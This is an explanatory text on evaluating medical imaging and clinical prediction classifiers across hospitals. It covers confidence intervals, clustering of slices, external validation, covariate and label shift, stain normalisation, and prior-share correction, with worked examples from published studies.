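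In a later version of their paper, Wang, Young and Wong clarify two points that the first version left open. The reward in their search depends on Chicago's labels and the pseudo-labels, never on the test children's true labels, so they did not tune the search to the test set. They also kept all 15 slices from each child on the same side of the split, which rules out slice-level leakage in this study. The accuracy figures still come from small test sets.

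### Fifteen slices from the same brain

Keeping a child's slices together prevents leakage, but the slices are still not independent evidence. If the classifier is wrong about one slice of a brain, it will probably be wrong about the next.

Let ρ be the correlation between right answers on two slices from the same child, let m be the number of slices per child, and let v be the variance of a single answer. The sum of a child's m answers has m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the child's average:

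(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance compared with the same number of independent slices. With m = 15, the design effect is 1 if ρ = 0, 8 if ρ = 0.5 and 15 if ρ = 1, when 15 slices from one child give no more information than one slice. The half-width grows with the square root of the design effect, so for Hong Kong it would be 6, 17 or 24 points.

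In the Hong Kong runs, ρ was probably close to 1, because many of the classifiers seem to have given nearly everyone the same answer. A classifier that does this gets all 15 of a child's slices right or all 15 wrong, which makes ρ equal to 1.

In practice researchers rarely need to estimate ρ, because the participant-level bootstrap takes account of it automatically. For the Hong Kong children it would work like this:

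1. Keep one trained classifier fixed and record its answers for all 17 children, with each child's 15 slices stored together.
2. Draw 17 children at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others (about six, on average) not at all. Each time a child comes up, all 15 slices come along.
3. Calculate the accuracy on this artificial group.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.
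5. Sort the accuracies and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

Drawing slices instead of children in the second step would bring back the error that the method is meant to avoid. André and colleagues similarly warn that including several images from one patient generally makes intervals too narrow unless the method allows for it. Their comparison, which assumes independent cases, found that this simple "percentile" version was the most dependable kind of bootstrap overall. It was also more dependable than the default in a popular Python library, which performed poorly for medians. But resampling can't make up for having too few patients. With ten cases, the percentile interval for accuracy contained the true value only 91% of the time, and if all four children in a test set are classified correctly, every artificial group will score 100%.

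### Repeating the training is not repeating the study

The published cochlear-implant intervals are about as wide as one would expect if they measured the spread between five runs. Because 17 is an odd number, the Hong Kong children can't be split evenly into high and low improvers. A classifier that calls every child a high improver gets 8 of the 17 right (47.06%), and one that calls every child a low improver gets 9 right (52.94%). Two runs of the first kind and three of the second average 50.6%, very close to the published 50.75%. The interval would then mostly reflect the gap between 47% and 53%.

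Repeating a run changes the random numbers that training starts from, or the portion of the Chicago data used for training, but the classifier is still tested on the same 17 children in Hong Kong. With 500 runs, an interval calculated from the repeated runs would shrink to about a quarter of a point on either side, but the next 17 children could still produce a very different result.

The spread between cross-validation folds is a poor substitute for a confidence interval. In ordinary cross-validation, each fold tests different people, so the spread includes some sampling error. But in five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their members, so the five results are not independent. When all five classifiers are then tested on the same outside group, the spread excludes the sampling error they share. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro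 and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for its tuberculosis classifiers. One model had an AUC of 0.65 ± 0.01 across folds at a new site, while the participant-level bootstrap gave an interval from 0.60 to 0.71.

André and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a way of training models from uncertainty about one model that is already trained. The spread between runs measures the first kind, so it helps a developer choosing between two training methods see how much luck each involves. It doesn't measure how well one finished classifier will do on the patients of the hospital that receives it.

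### Intervals for the AUC

The AUC compares every positive case with every negative one, so eight high improvers and nine low improvers give 72 pairs. Treating these as 72 independent trials would be wrong, because each child takes part in eight or nine of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula from 1982 allows for the overlap. For an AUC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases, the variance is

[ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

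Q₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both score higher than one random negative case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive case scores higher than two random negative ones. If scores are distributed as the formula assumes, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). DeLong's method, a common alternative, estimates the variance from the observed scores without that assumption. The participant-level bootstrap also works if the AUC replaces accuracy in the third step.

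For Hong Kong, with A = 0.5, the standard error is 0.14 and the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.78. Wang, Young and Wong report a much narrower interval, 0.496 to 0.504, because the classifiers barely distinguished between children. Their AUC seems to be calculated from yes-or-no answers, and on that measure a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores exactly 0.5 on any group of children.

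### How often papers report intervals

Readers can check whether a confidence interval is too narrow, but most medical imaging papers don't report one. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in images) from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging society. Only one paper reported confidence intervals, and 54.8% reported no measure of variability.

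The team could reconstruct the missing intervals for 77 of the papers, using a relationship between average scores and their spread that they had found in data from earlier competitions. Papers usually measured quality by the Dice score, which is 0 when two outlines do not overlap and 1 when they match. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, while the best method typically led the second best by 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the best method's interval.

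That does not quite mean that 64.9% of the wins were luck, because both methods are tested on the same images and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score alone. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) took this into account for 347 papers from the same conference, 126 of them on classification. They estimated the probability that the supposedly better method was not really better from the reported scores, the size of the test set and how often two models tend to be right about the same images. Papers do not report the last of these, so the team used typical values from other data and checked that higher and lower values led to the same conclusion.

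More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation tested whether the difference could be chance. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. The median test set in classification had 500 images, and Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that demonstrating a typical one-point gain in accuracy would take at least eight times as many. The calculation treats images as independent, so the requirement is probably higher when several come from one patient. Companies face a stricter rule than academics. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals in applications for AI-based medical devices, as André and colleagues note.

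### From the tested site to the next one

Even a correctly calculated confidence interval from one hospital describes accuracy only at that hospital. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) notes that such intervals measure variability under random sampling from a given test distribution and don't account for any shift after deployment. Testing 10,000 patients in Melbourne would give a very precise estimate of accuracy there but very little information about accuracy in Sydney.

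To estimate how a classifier will do at the next site, one needs results from several sites and a model of how they differ. The standard choice is a random-effects model. It assumes that the accuracy measured at site i, yᵢ, is the sum of three parts:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true accuracy across all sites of this kind, uᵢ is the amount by which site i truly differs from the average, and eᵢ is the sampling error from testing a limited number of patients there. The variance of uᵢ, written τ², measures real differences between sites. After tests at k sites, the prediction interval for the true accuracy at a new one is

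μ̂ ± t √( τ̂² + SE(μ̂)² )

where hats mark estimates, SE(μ̂) is the standard error of the average, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

Suppose five hospitals test a classifier on 400 patients each and measure accuracies of 86%, 83%, 80%, 77% and 74%. The average is 80%. The variance of the five results is 22.5 squared percentage points. Sampling error accounts for about 4.0 of this, leaving 18.5 for τ̂², the estimated variance between sites. The squared standard error of the average is 22.5/5 = 4.5. With five sites, t is 3.18, so the prediction interval for accuracy at a new site is 80 ± 3.18 × √(18.5 + 4.5), or roughly 65% to 95%.

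| Question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Accuracy if all 2,000 patients came from one population | 78% to 82% |
| Average accuracy across hospitals like these five | 74% to 86% |
| True accuracy at a sixth hospital | 65% to 95% |

Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow the last interval, because most of its width comes from differences between hospitals. With 20 hospitals and the same variance, it would run from 71% to 89%. The method also assumes that the sixth hospital is similar to the first five, which would not hold if, say, it were the only one to use a different scanner. Leave-one-site-out results fit the model only approximately, because the classifiers share most of their training data. For accuracies near 100%, statisticians do the calculation on a log-odds scale, which keeps the interval from extending above 100%.

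With three sites, t rises to 12.7 and the prediction interval is too wide to be useful, so it is better to report every site separately and highlight the worst. The same applies when a good average would not make up for one bad hospital, as in a screening programme, where a low miss rate at one clinic does not make missed cancers at another acceptable. For example, *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis* (2021) ran leave-one-site-out tests at four sites. Its models had average accuracies between 59.9% and 63.8% for predicting symptoms, but results at single sites ranged from 53.0% to 69.7%. Models tested on patients from Utrecht, who had more severe symptoms at the start, tended to do worse than average.

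Utrecht's sample was also smaller, and the worst site's result can be low partly by chance. If a classifier were exactly 80% accurate at each of five hospitals and each tested 50 patients, the lowest of the five results would still average about 73%. The worst site's accuracy should therefore be reported with that site's sample size and confidence interval.

A hospital considering a classifier can also test it on its own patients. In the invented example, a local test of 100 patients would give an interval of about 8 points either side, half the width of the interval predicted from five other hospitals. *All models are local* (2023) goes further, arguing that repeated local tests should replace external validation, which is often the final check before a model is used.

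### Predicting remission in schizophrenia

The best-known demonstration that good results may not hold elsewhere is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), which used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients' symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. The trials recorded outcomes for 1,513 patients, including one group of teenagers, one of older adults and one of patients in their first episode of illness. All five used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start, so they were probably more alike than ordinary clinics are. The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, and it used 217 variables per patient.

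Because remission rates ranged from 24% among the older adults to 47% among first-episode patients, the study reported balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50% regardless of the share of patients who reach remission.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
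| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues concluded that the models did no better than chance outside the trial in which they were developed. A PsychiatryOnline news report, *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), went further and stated that the programs "failed to break 50%" in a different trial. The average was slightly higher, at 54%, and a result can miss statistical significance because the trial is small. In the trial of older adults, only 24 of the 99 patients with outcomes went into remission. By the binomial formula, the 95% confidence interval for a balanced accuracy near 50% extends about 11 points either side, so the trial could easily fail to distinguish a true value of 58% from chance. At least in the larger trials, the results do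 rule out anything like the 72% that the models achieved on their own training data.

Chekroud and colleagues suggested that patients differ too much between trials, that the trials did not collect the right information, or that outcomes depend too heavily on context. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed the simpler explanation that 217 variables were too many for so few patients. They mixed patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the original five, before splitting them, so that differences between trials could not cause a failure. With 33 variables, mostly symptom ratings, an elastic net reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. When they added 184 variables of random noise, its accuracy fell to 54%, the same as in the original study. The noise also lowered the accuracy of random forests, which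 combine many decision trees, from 61% to 53%.

They then trained a combination of five methods on the 33 variables. Balanced accuracy was 63% with 4,384 training patients, and 68% on three further trials not used in training. When they left out one of the 18 trials at a time, 16 results fell within the 95% range expected for random groups of patients of the same size. About one of the 18 would fall outside that range by chance, so two is weak evidence that the trials differ.

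The reply makes a good case that too many variables can produce a result of 54% without any shift. It does not directly explain why the original models reached 60% in cross-validation, when they were trained on fewer patients. One possible reason is that Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same folds that supplied the 60%, which tends to inflate the figure. If so, the real drop in accuracy between trials was smaller than it appeared. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not exclude a role for differences between trials. They also call their own accuracy far from clinically useful and note that it may reflect the trivial fact that patients who start close to the cut-off for remission need less improvement to reach it.

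Other research on psychiatric predictions does not settle the dispute. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, found 28 studies that tested a model on outside data and rated most of them at high risk of bias. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) examined whether predicted probabilities matched outcomes. A model developed on patients with established schizophrenia had an average calibration error of 0.16 in its original sample and 0.23 among first-episode patients, for whom it overestimated the risk of not recovering. A label shift would produce that pattern if first-episode patients recover more often, as they did in the trials Chekroud and colleagues used.

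## Tumour images from five hospitals: when mainly the inputs change

The cochlear-implant centres differed in scanners, ages, languages and tests, so it was hard to tell which difference made the classifier fail. Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer slides from the Netherlands, allows a cleaner comparison. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes it as one of ten standard tests of how classifiers handle unfamiliar data. The images come from five hospitals, but the task and labelling rule are the same for all five, and half of each hospital's images show a tumour.

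### Purple and pink

Breast cancer that spreads often reaches the lymph nodes first. To look for it, a laboratory cuts a node into thin slices and stains them with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the stained slices. The colours in the image depend on the thickness of the slice, the strength of the dyes, the staining time and the make of scanner. In the example images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from Utrecht's university hospital is markedly more purple than tissue from Nijmegen's.

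Koh and colleagues took ten slides from each hospital and cut them into 455,954 overlapping square patches, each 96 pixels wide. A patch counts as tumour if pathologists marked any tumour in its central 32 × 32 pixels. Developers train on three hospitals, choose settings on a fourth and run the final test on the fifth, which Koh and colleagues picked because its patches looked the most different. According to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), three of the five centres used 3DHistech scanners, one used Philips and one used Hamamatsu. If the centres have the same numbers in that paper as in WILDS, the test hospital used the Philips scanner and none of the training images came from that make.

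Koh and colleagues left out patches until each hospital had equal numbers of both classes, which removes label shift. The shared labelling rule makes concept shift unlikely. A change of stain or scanner can still alter what a single colour implies, but a patch has thousands of pixels, and the tissue around a nucleus usually shows how strong the dye was. A given patch therefore implies nearly the same probability of tumour at every hospital, as covariate shift requires. However, ten slides per hospital are too few to ensure that patients at all five have similar tumours.

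### The original gap

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, ten times from scratch with different random seeds.

| Source of the patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital, used to choose settings | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital, used for the final test | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

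To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity caused much of the loss.

The 93.2%, however, is probably too high a starting point, because those patches came from the same 30 slides as the training data and neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their pixels. This creates a risk of the same kind of leakage that can affect slices of one brain. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, kept training and test patients separate. Their ResNet-18, another standard network trained from scratch, had a balanced accuracy of about 82% on new patients from the training hospitals and 68% at the test hospital. By this measure the gap is closer to 15 points than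 23, although the 82% comes from only three patients.

At the test hospital, the ResNet detected 44.5% of the tumour patches and correctly classified 90.7% of the normal ones. The AUC also fell from 0.98 to 0.77, so a lower cut-off would have caught more tumour patches but would not have solved the problem.

The ten original runs differed only in their random numbers, yet their accuracy at the test hospital varied widely. Training images do not determine how a network treats colours they do not contain, so two networks that agree on familiar patches can disagree on unfamiliar ones. Koh and colleagues found that some runs did well at every hospital but could not be reliably identified from the training and validation data. The spread between runs also leaves out variation due to which patients a hospital contributes. When Siddique and colleagues resampled the test hospital's nine patients,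 the 95% interval for the ResNet's AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.85.

A DenseNet-121 trained from scratch in the same way still performs poorly at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.6% at the training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth.

### Foundation models

Developers can get much better results by starting from a pathology foundation model, a large encoder trained on tissue images, usually by self-supervision, for use in many tasks. Phikon, for example, was trained on about 40 million images. For Camelyon17, researchers typically freeze such an encoder and train only a final layer on the labelled patches.

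Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS (test)*, a list of published scores, gives 2023 accuracies of 97.1% for Phikon and 97.0% for Virchow, another pathology model. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs reached 93.4%, so most of the improvement over 70% does not require pathology images. Training on photographs, which show objects in many colours and kinds of light, probably makes an encoder less sensitive to a change of stain.

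In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) set a harder test by training on one hospital at a time and testing on each of the others, which gives 20 pairs of training and test hospitals. Average AUCs for eight frozen encoders ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs, to 0.996 for Virchow2. Little room remains to improve the ranking of patches on this task, but the predicted probabilities can still be unreliable. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used Phikon's representations with a classifier that averages over many plausible decision rules. This classifier reduced calibration error by up to 88% compared with the neural networks and the other Gaussian process method they tried, with the largest gains under distribution shift.

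These encoders still encode which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index that compares how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the representation have the same cancer type with how many come from the same medical centre. If 30 have the same cancer type and 40 come from the same centre, the ratio is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models tested.

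PathoROB, a later benchmark, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres and includes Camelyon images. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also uses this benchmark. Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the index, where 1 would be full robustness. Further training can raise these scores. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the score of every encoder tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, and scores converged towards about 0.9. The largest gains were on Camelyon, and the representations lost little of the information that separates the classes.

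Traces of the hospital in a representation do harm only if the final layer relies on them. Training on Camelyon17 does little to encourage this, because half the patches from every training hospital show a tumour, so the hospital does not help to predict the label. If one hospital had supplied most of the tumours, its colours would have helped to predict the label during training, and an accuracy of 97% elsewhere would be much less likely. The high scores on Camelyon17 may therefore overstate how well the same encoders would work on data collected without such balancing.

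### Weighting the training cases

The classic remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000. It gives more weight to training cases that are common at the target. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, or penalty, when a classifier f gives the answer f(x) and the true label is y. The average loss at the target is

R_target(f) = Σₓ p_target(x) Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

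Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same at both sites. Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) gives

R_target(f) = Σₓ p_source(x) w(x) Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each case's loss multiplied by w(x). Developers with n labelled source cases can therefore estimate the target loss as

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

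and train the classifier to reduce it. They need images from the target to work out the weights, but no labels.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that there are only three kinds of patch.

| Kind of patch | Chance of tumour at both sites | Share at source | Share at target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, pale nuclei | 10% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Small, dark nuclei | 90% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
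| Large, pale nuclei | 90% | 10% | 40% | 4 |

Half the patches are tumour at each site, as in Camelyon17. A very simple classifier might be limited to one feature, darkness or size. At the source, the rule "dark nuclei mean tumour" correctly classifies 82% of all patches (45% + 36% + 1%, the correct answers for each kind of patch). The rule "large nuclei mean tumour" correctly classifies 58% (45% + 4% + 9%), so ordinary training would choose darkness.

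With the weights, the score for darkness becomes 45% × 1 + 36% × 0.25 + 1% × 4 = 58%, and the score for size becomes 45% × 1 + 4% × 0.25 + 9% × 4 = 82%. These equal the two rules' accuracies at the target, so weighted training would select the size rule. Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 weighted source patches give about as much information as 471 unweighted ones.

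A more flexible classifier could use both features and label a patch as tumour if its nuclei are dark or large. It would be right 90% of the time at both sites, and training would find this rule with or without weights. Weights matter when a classifier has to give up accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others. A large neural network can often fit every training label, and a case with almost no loss adds almost nothing to the total loss, whatever its weight. The weights still have some effect if developers stop training early or otherwise limit how closely the network can fit.

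Neither flexibility nor weighting helps with images that have no counterpart at the source. If the target also had violet patches and the source had none, computing w(x) for them would require dividing by zero, and there would be no labelled violet patch to weight. Patches that are very rare at the source cause nearly as much trouble. If a kind of patch made up 0.1% of the source and 40% of the target, its weight would be 400. A training set of 1,000 patches would contain about one patch of that kind, and it would carry about 40% of the total weight.

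Real patches hardly ever repeat, so developers cannot count how often each occurs. They can instead train a second classifier to tell source images from target images. With equal numbers from each site, each training image's weight is the estimated probability that it comes from the target divided by the probability that it comes from the source. An image that is 99% likely to be from the source gets a weight of about 0.01. Because classifiers can identify the medical centre so accurately from most foundation models' representations, nearly all training images would get tiny weights and a few unusual ones would dominate.

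### Changing the colours instead

Stain normalisation tries to make images from every hospital look as if one laboratory had stained them. It uses the way dyes absorb light. If one layer of dye lets through 25% of red light, two layers let through 25% of 25%, or 6.25%. Taking the negative logarithm (to base 10) turns these figures into 0.60 and 1.20, so doubling the dye doubles the value. On this scale, called optical density, a pixel's colour is approximately

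OD = h·H + e·E

Here H and E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, each written as three numbers for red, green and blue, and h and e are the amounts of each dye at that pixel. The widely used Macenko method, from 2009, estimates H and E from the image itself and solves for h and e at every pixel. It then redraws the image with the same pattern of dyes but the dye colours and typical intensity of a reference image.

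Colour augmentation changes the training images rather than the target images. Each time a patch is used in training, the program randomly shifts its colours and keeps its label. Because the network trains on the same tumour in many shades, it is less likely to rely on any one of them. Augmentation can produce labelled images in colours that none of the source hospitals had, which importance weighting cannot do.

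Koh and colleagues tried three general-purpose robustness methods, which do not assume that colour is the problem and use only the hospital labels in the training data. CORAL aligns the averages and covariances of the hospitals' features. IRM looks for features for which the same final layer works best at every hospital, and Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest loss. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists later results with the same DenseNet-121 network. The methods listed include LISA, which trains on blends of images, and ContriMix, which recombines the tissue in one image with the staining of another.

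| Training method | Uses colour or staining specifically | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 70.3% |
| CORAL | No | 59.5% |
| IRM | No | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | No | 68.4% |
| LISA | No | 77.1% |
| Targeted colour augmentation | Yes | 92.1% |
| ContriMix | Yes | 94.6% |

The scores come from different teams, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 77% and 92% is large. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO had to infer what varies between hospitals from only three training hospitals. People who design a colour augmentation already know that staining varies and that it should not affect the diagnosis. For this reason, WILDS has separate leaderboards, one of which bars colour-specific techniques and pretrained networks. On a new problem, developers might not know in advance which variation to imitate.

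Siddique and colleagues, who work for a company that develops its own classifier, use a related idea. Their program measures each pixel's colour partly relative to the average of its image, so a uniformly darker stain changes the measurements less. The program has 10,550 adjustable numbers, compared with the ResNet's 11 million, and was 86.8% accurate at the test hospital. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team tried four versions of its method and one of the ResNet. The team also did not test the relative colour measurement separately, so the advantage may come from another part of the design.

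Correcting the colours does not remove every difference between hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues normalised the stains and also corrected the model's representations, but performance still dropped across centres. Tissue preparation can also change texture and sharpness, which colour correction cannot undo.

### When the labels may have changed too

Few slide collections are labelled as uniformly as Camelyon17. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize tumour in breast tissue using three labelled collections, TCGA, TIGER and BRACS. They added pseudo-labelled patches from a fourth collection and compared two ways of producing the pseudo-labels. One used an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled patches, and the other used a self-supervised encoder with a final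 layer trained on the same patches.

They then retrained the best version of each method without any BRACS data and tested it on 271 BRACS patches from 22 patients.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | AUC on the original test set | AUC on BRACS after training without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.92) | 0.74 (0.66 to 0.82) | 0.11 |
| Self-supervised encoder | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) | 0.78 (0.70 to 0.85) | 0.08 |

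The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap enough that the exact size of the losses and the advantage of the self-supervised encoder are both uncertain. Besides the small sample and its different class balance, Zhaksylyk and colleagues give two main explanations for the loss. BRACS came from a different scanner and staining process, and its annotations describe a range of lesions, which the team had to reduce to "tumour" or "non-tumour". The same borderline lesion could be labelled differently in BRACS and TCGA. A network that had learned TCGA's labelling rule perfectly would then lose accuracy on BRACS even if their colours were identical.

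The paper also contradicts itself about whether the colours were standardised. Its methods section describes stain normalisation of all tissue, using the Macenko method with a fixed reference image. But the passage on the fall in AUC gives the lack of stain normalisation as a reason for the loss. If the methods section is right, differences in dye colour are a weaker explanation and annotation is a stronger one.

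The two AUCs in each row also come from different patients. Almost 99% of the patches in the original test set came from TCGA, and BRACS patches may be harder for any classifier, which would explain part of the loss. Koh and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a slide from the test hospital to the training data. Zhaksylyk and colleagues could do something similar with fairly little extra work, because their original networks were trained partly on BRACS patches from other patients. Testing those networks on the same 271 patches would show how much of the loss came from leaving BRACS out.

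That comparison would still not separate the effects of the scanner and the annotation, because a network trained on BRACS can learn both its colours and its labelling rule. To separate them, pathologists could relabel the BRACS patches by TCGA's rule and leave the images unchanged. Any recovery in AUC would then be due to the labels. Zhaksylyk and colleagues propose a complementary experiment that leaves out each of at least four institutions in turn and trains the networks both with and without stain normalisation.

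## A rare artery on knee scans: when mainly the share of positives changes

In most medical data, unlike in Camelyon17, the share of positives differs between sites. With rare conditions, developers often create the difference themselves by including extra positive cases in the training sample, because a random sample would contain too few for a network to learn from. Aihara, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, trained a network on such an enriched sample and then tested it at a hospital where the condition was six times rarer.

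The condition is a harmless anatomical variant. In between 0.4% and 6% of people, an artery of the lower leg branches off higher than usual and runs between the shinbone and a muscle behind the knee. Surgeons can injure it during knee operations, and radiologists can overlook it on a scan.

### The knee-scan study

The researchers took 1,200 scans from a private Brazilian network whose reports mentioned the artery, and 1,200 random scans whose reports did not. Radiologists labelled every slice and found that about 241 of the scans in the first group were normal. In the final set of 2,315 scans, 37.7% showed the artery. The external test used 617 scans from a public university hospital, of which 37 (6.0%) showed it.

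The network scores each slice of a scan and flags the scan if the average score exceeds 0.17. This cut-off gave the highest F1 on a separate part of the training hospitals' data. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the proportion of flagged scans that really show the artery.

| Measure | Internal test (36.5% positive) | External test (6.0% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 97.2% |
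| Specificity | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 66.0% |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The network ranked scans almost as well as before and missed almost no arteries, but a third of its alarms were now false. The 95% interval for the external precision runs from 52% to 78%. (The published counts of 35 hits, 1 miss, 18 false alarms and 536 correctly cleared scans add up to 590 instead of 617, though they do reproduce the published percentages.)

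Aihara and colleagues attribute the fall in precision partly to the lower share of positives. They also mention sicker patients, older scanners and a busier hospital, all of which could change the images. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their internal values, a 6% share of positives would have given a precision of about 85%. The remaining 19 points of the fall come from a rise in the false alarm rate among normal scans, from 1.1% to 3.1%. At the internal test's share of positives, the same rise would have lowered precision by only about 3 points. When positives are rare, even a small loss of specificity lowers precision a lot. The size of the loss of specificity here is uncertain, since the internal figure depends on about three false alarms among 289 normal scans.

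The sensitivity estimate may also be too high. Most of the positive scans came from a search of reports, so a radiologist had already noticed the artery in them. Arteries that people overlook may be harder for a network to detect too.

### The same classifier at two sites

To see the effect of the share alone, assume a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% at both sites. Its precision is

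precision = share × sensitivity / [share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × (1 − specificity)]

Among 1,000 scans of which 37.7% show the artery, as in the training data, the classifier flags 339 of the 377 that show it and 31 of the 623 that do not, so its precision is 92%. Among 1,000 scans at the new hospital, it flags 54 of the 60 that show the artery and 47 of the 940 that do not. Its precision falls to 53%, while its accuracy rises from 93% to 95%.

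A hospital that knows its own share of positives can correct the scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a scan shows the artery equal the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the scan) multiplied by how much more often such a scan occurs with the artery than without it. This second factor depends only on p(x|y), so under label shift it is the same at both sites. The prior odds fall from 0.377/0.623 = 0.605 to 0.06/0.94 = 0.064, so the hospital multiplies every scan's odds by 0.064/0.605, or about 0.105. A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4, which become 0.42 after correction, giving a score of about 0.30.

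For any number of classes, let w(y) be the target share of class y divided by its source share. The corrected probability is

p_target(y|x) = w(y) p_source(y|x) / Σ_y′ w(y′) p_source(y′|x)

With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the scans, so the AUC stays the same. The correction requires calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, 80% of scans with a score of 0.80 show the artery. The knee network's scores are probably not calibrated, because they are averages over slices. If the artery is visible on only some slices, a clearly positive scan can have a low average. That may be why a cut-off as low as 0.17 worked best.

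### Estimating the share without labels

A new hospital often doesn't know its share of positives. Counting the flagged scans would give 10.1% in the example, well above the true 6%, because nearly half the flags are false. But if the sensitivity and specificity are known, the true share q has to satisfy

0.101 = 0.90 q + 0.05 (1 − q)

and therefore

q = (0.101 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.06

Lipton and colleagues extended this calculation to any number of classes. They called it black box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's answers and no knowledge of how it reaches them. (After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.) Let C_ij be the proportion of source cases that belong to class j and receive the answer i. These numbers form the confusion matrix C, which developers measure on labelled source cases that they kept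 out of training. Let μ_i be the proportion of target cases that receive the answer i. Under label shift,

μ_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j, or μ = Cw, so that w = C⁻¹μ

For the knee example the equations are

0.101 = 0.339 w₁ + 0.031 w₀
0.899 = 0.038 w₁ + 0.592 w₀

where w₁ belongs to scans with the artery and w₀ to normal scans. The solution is w₁ = 0.159 and w₀ = 1.509. Multiplying w₁ by the source share of 37.7% gives 6%, and w₁/w₀ is the factor of 0.105 used to correct the odds.

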